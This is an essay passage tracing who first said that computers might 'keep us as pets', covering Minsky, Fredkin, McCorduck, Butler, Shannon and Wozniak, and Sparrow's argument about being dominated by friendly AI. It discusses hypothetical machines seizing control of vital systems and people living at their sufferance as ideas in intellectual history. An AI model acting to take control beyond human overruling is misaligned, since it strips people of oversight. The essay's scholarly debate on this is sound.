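In 2001 *American Heritage* printed a version with the opposite meaning: "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." The magazine reported that Minsky added this to his 1967 forecast about artificial intelligence. If he did, he was joking about pets three years before the *Life* article. But *American Heritage* gives no source, and ten years from 1967 is 1977, which is within the range of dates Minsky gave Darrach for a machine of average human intelligence. The sentence looks like a combination of two remarks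 from *Life*. It also makes Minsky's view seem closer to Fredkin's, since machines that won't even keep us as pets have presumably lost interest in us.

Goethe-Institut's *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on humans and machines, moves the line to the 1980s. It says Feigenbaum imagined library books that communicate with one another, and Minsky commented, "Maybe they'll keep us as pets." Feigenbaum did tell a story about Minsky and the library of the future, but in it Minsky pretended to be looking back from fifty years ahead and marveled that the books in a library had once not talked to each other. The essayist may have replaced this Minsky joke with the one about pets.

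The Sacramento State slide credits an unnamed SRI scientist with "Maybe they'll keep us as pets," and McCorduck paraphrases Fredkin as saying "maybe they'd keep us as pets." Neither version includes Minsky's "if we're lucky." A looser version of the joke may have gone around the field without being credited to anyone in particular, in which case Fredkin could easily have told it. But anyone who half remembered Minsky's "they might decide to" would also naturally say "maybe." McCorduck and Feigenbaum wrote *The Fifth Generation* together in the early 1980s, and it would be a sensible place to look for a common source.

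### Quotation pages and a philosophy paper

The copy of Wikiquote's *Marvin Minsky* page has the three sentences exactly as *Life* printed them, with the date and page number. It doesn't mention Darrach, so a reader could suppose Minsky wrote the words for the magazine himself. The page also leaves out the paragraphs about control that lead up to the quotation.

The version on Quotewise joins three passages, in this order: the forecast of human-level intelligence in three to eight years, the pets remark from near the end of the article, and Minsky's complaint that the Pentagon would not listen. Minsky's words are genuine, and dots mark the joins. But "Once the computers got control" now directly follows "its powers will be incalculable," which makes it sound as if the machine takes over because it is so powerful, and does so within about nine years. In *Life*, many pages separate those two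 sentences, including the whole argument about dependence on computers.

*This week in The History of AI*, an AIWS page, calls the robot "Shakey the Dog," although Shakey had wheels and Darrach thought it looked at first glance like an ice-cream wagon. The page does correctly explain the pets line as a warning against letting computers control vital systems, which Searle failed to do.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes all three sentences accurately and cites page 68, but he introduces them as Minsky's reply "when asked about humanity's future relationship with computers." Darrach reports no such question. A few paragraphs later, he asks Minsky whether the human brain is out of date and writes that Minsky "replied," so Sparrow may have attached that question to the wrong remark. This matters because an answer about humanity's future sounds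 like a general forecast, when Minsky was describing what could follow a particular failure. Meckien (2024), in *Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*, a notice for a talk by Sparrow, repeats the framing but quotes only the last of the three sentences.

Sparrow's argument depends on the middle sentence, "We would survive at their sufferance," which shorter versions omit. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. A dog with a kind owner is still subject to the owner's whims. A superintelligent machine that could defeat every human attempt to limit it would dominate us in the same way, however friendly it was. Sparrow argues that even if a friendly machine asked people what they wanted and then did it, we would be free only if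 we could also overrule it. He concludes that we should halt research that might lead to such a machine.

Much therefore depends on whether people could build a very capable machine and still be able to overrule it. Sparrow doubts that they could. Minsky and Papert, who wanted the problem of control solved first, evidently thought it was worth trying.

By then the image was circulating without Minsky's name. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for *Reason* magazine from a conference of about 600 people, Bailey (2007) posed the idea as a question in both the headline and the first sentence, without attributing it to anyone. Fortune (2019) quoted the technologist Pablos Holman telling an audience that "if all goes south and we become pets for robots or grey goo," they could blame only themselves. (Grey goo is an imagined swarm of tiny machines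 that consumes everything in order to copy itself.) Holman grouped becoming pets with extinction, whereas Minsky had described it as what might happen if we were lucky.

### How Fredkin's words traveled

Fredkin's remarks reached later readers by two routes. One was his obituary, which quoted the 1977 interview. Greenspun repeats the quotation from the obituary and introduces Fredkin as optimistic about artificial intelligence. That description fits the passage, in which Fredkin says that we "already have the engineering" for a thinking machine and need only add the science.

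The alarming remarks came from McCorduck's 1979 book. In July 2013 a commenter on an online forum about rationality and AI posted long extracts from it that Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had pointed out. The commenter grouped Fredkin's words by subject, then added Minsky's remarks, from later in the same chapter, about a possible disaster.

The commenter credited each passage to the right man, and no passage mentions pets. But Fredkin's name appears only once, at the top of a long post, and Minsky's only near the bottom. A hurried reader who already knew the line from *Life* could have concluded that Fredkin made all the predictions people credit to him. Searches have found no proven case of this mistake, however, and the post cannot explain McCorduck's memoir, because she had conducted the interviews herself.

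### People as horses, dogs and cranes

The idea that machines might keep people as domestic animals is much older than Fredkin or Minsky. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man." He thought the machines would treat us well because they would need us to feed and repair them, but he still urged people to destroy the machines. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* carries a summary by the journalist Benj Edwards, who treats the letter as an early version of today's worries about AI.

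*Computers aren’t so smart, after all (1974)* reports that in the 1960s John Wilkinson of the University of California wanted to set up sanctuaries for human beings, "as we establish refuges for condors and whooping cranes." TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* reprints a remark by Shannon, the founder of information theory, that he could picture a time when we would be to robots "what dogs are to humans." He added that he was rooting for the machines. Shannon was also an MIT professor, and people usually trace the remark to a 1987 interview in *Omni* magazine, so someone who vaguely remembers an MIT scientist of the 1980s comparing people to dogs may be thinking of him.

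Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak seems to regard the idea as his own. In ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, he says it came to him a few years earlier and that he then began feeding his dog steak and chicken, on the principle of "do unto others."

These people compared humans to similar animals for different reasons. Butler and Wozniak both expected the machines to need us, Wilkinson wanted people to protect one another from automation, and Minsky was counting on luck. A pet is the most familiar example of a creature that lives with a cleverer and more powerful one, so two people who use the image need not have a common source. Shared wording is better evidence of borrowing. Searle's "lucky" and "keep us" tie his version to Minsky's, while Shannon's remark has none of Minsky's wording and is built much more like Butler's. If an interview turns up in which Fredkin compares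 people to dogs, the comparison alone will reveal little about where he got the idea, but if he also says "if we're lucky," he and Minsky were probably telling the same joke.

### How a mix-up could have happened

Searches have found no text that attributes Minsky's exact sentence to Fredkin, and no writer who points out or corrects a confusion between the two men. People who credit Fredkin may have read McCorduck's memoir, in which case only McCorduck could have confused them.

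The laboratory Fredkin and Minsky shared is a weak explanation for the confusion. Project MAC employed many people, and a careless reader of *Life* would have had more reason to pick Papert, whom the article names. McCorduck also knew the group well and was unlikely to confuse two colleagues merely because they worked in the same place.

Her own research is a more likely cause. She quoted both men on the same subject in the same chapter and could easily have confused the two conversations later. Or she may have misremembered Fredkin's remark about tidbits as one about pets, without any influence from Minsky.

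But the two men were friends, and friends repeat each other's jokes, so Fredkin may really have told her this one. People also tend to misattribute quotations to the more famous person, which in artificial intelligence meant Minsky, and most of the stray versions of the pets line were credited to him. Crediting Fredkin with Minsky's line would have been the opposite mistake, which is some reason to trust her. This counts only slightly in her favor, because she was remembering people she knew rather than passing on a famous saying. Her notes or tapes from the 1970s, if they survive, would be much better evidence than these guesses.
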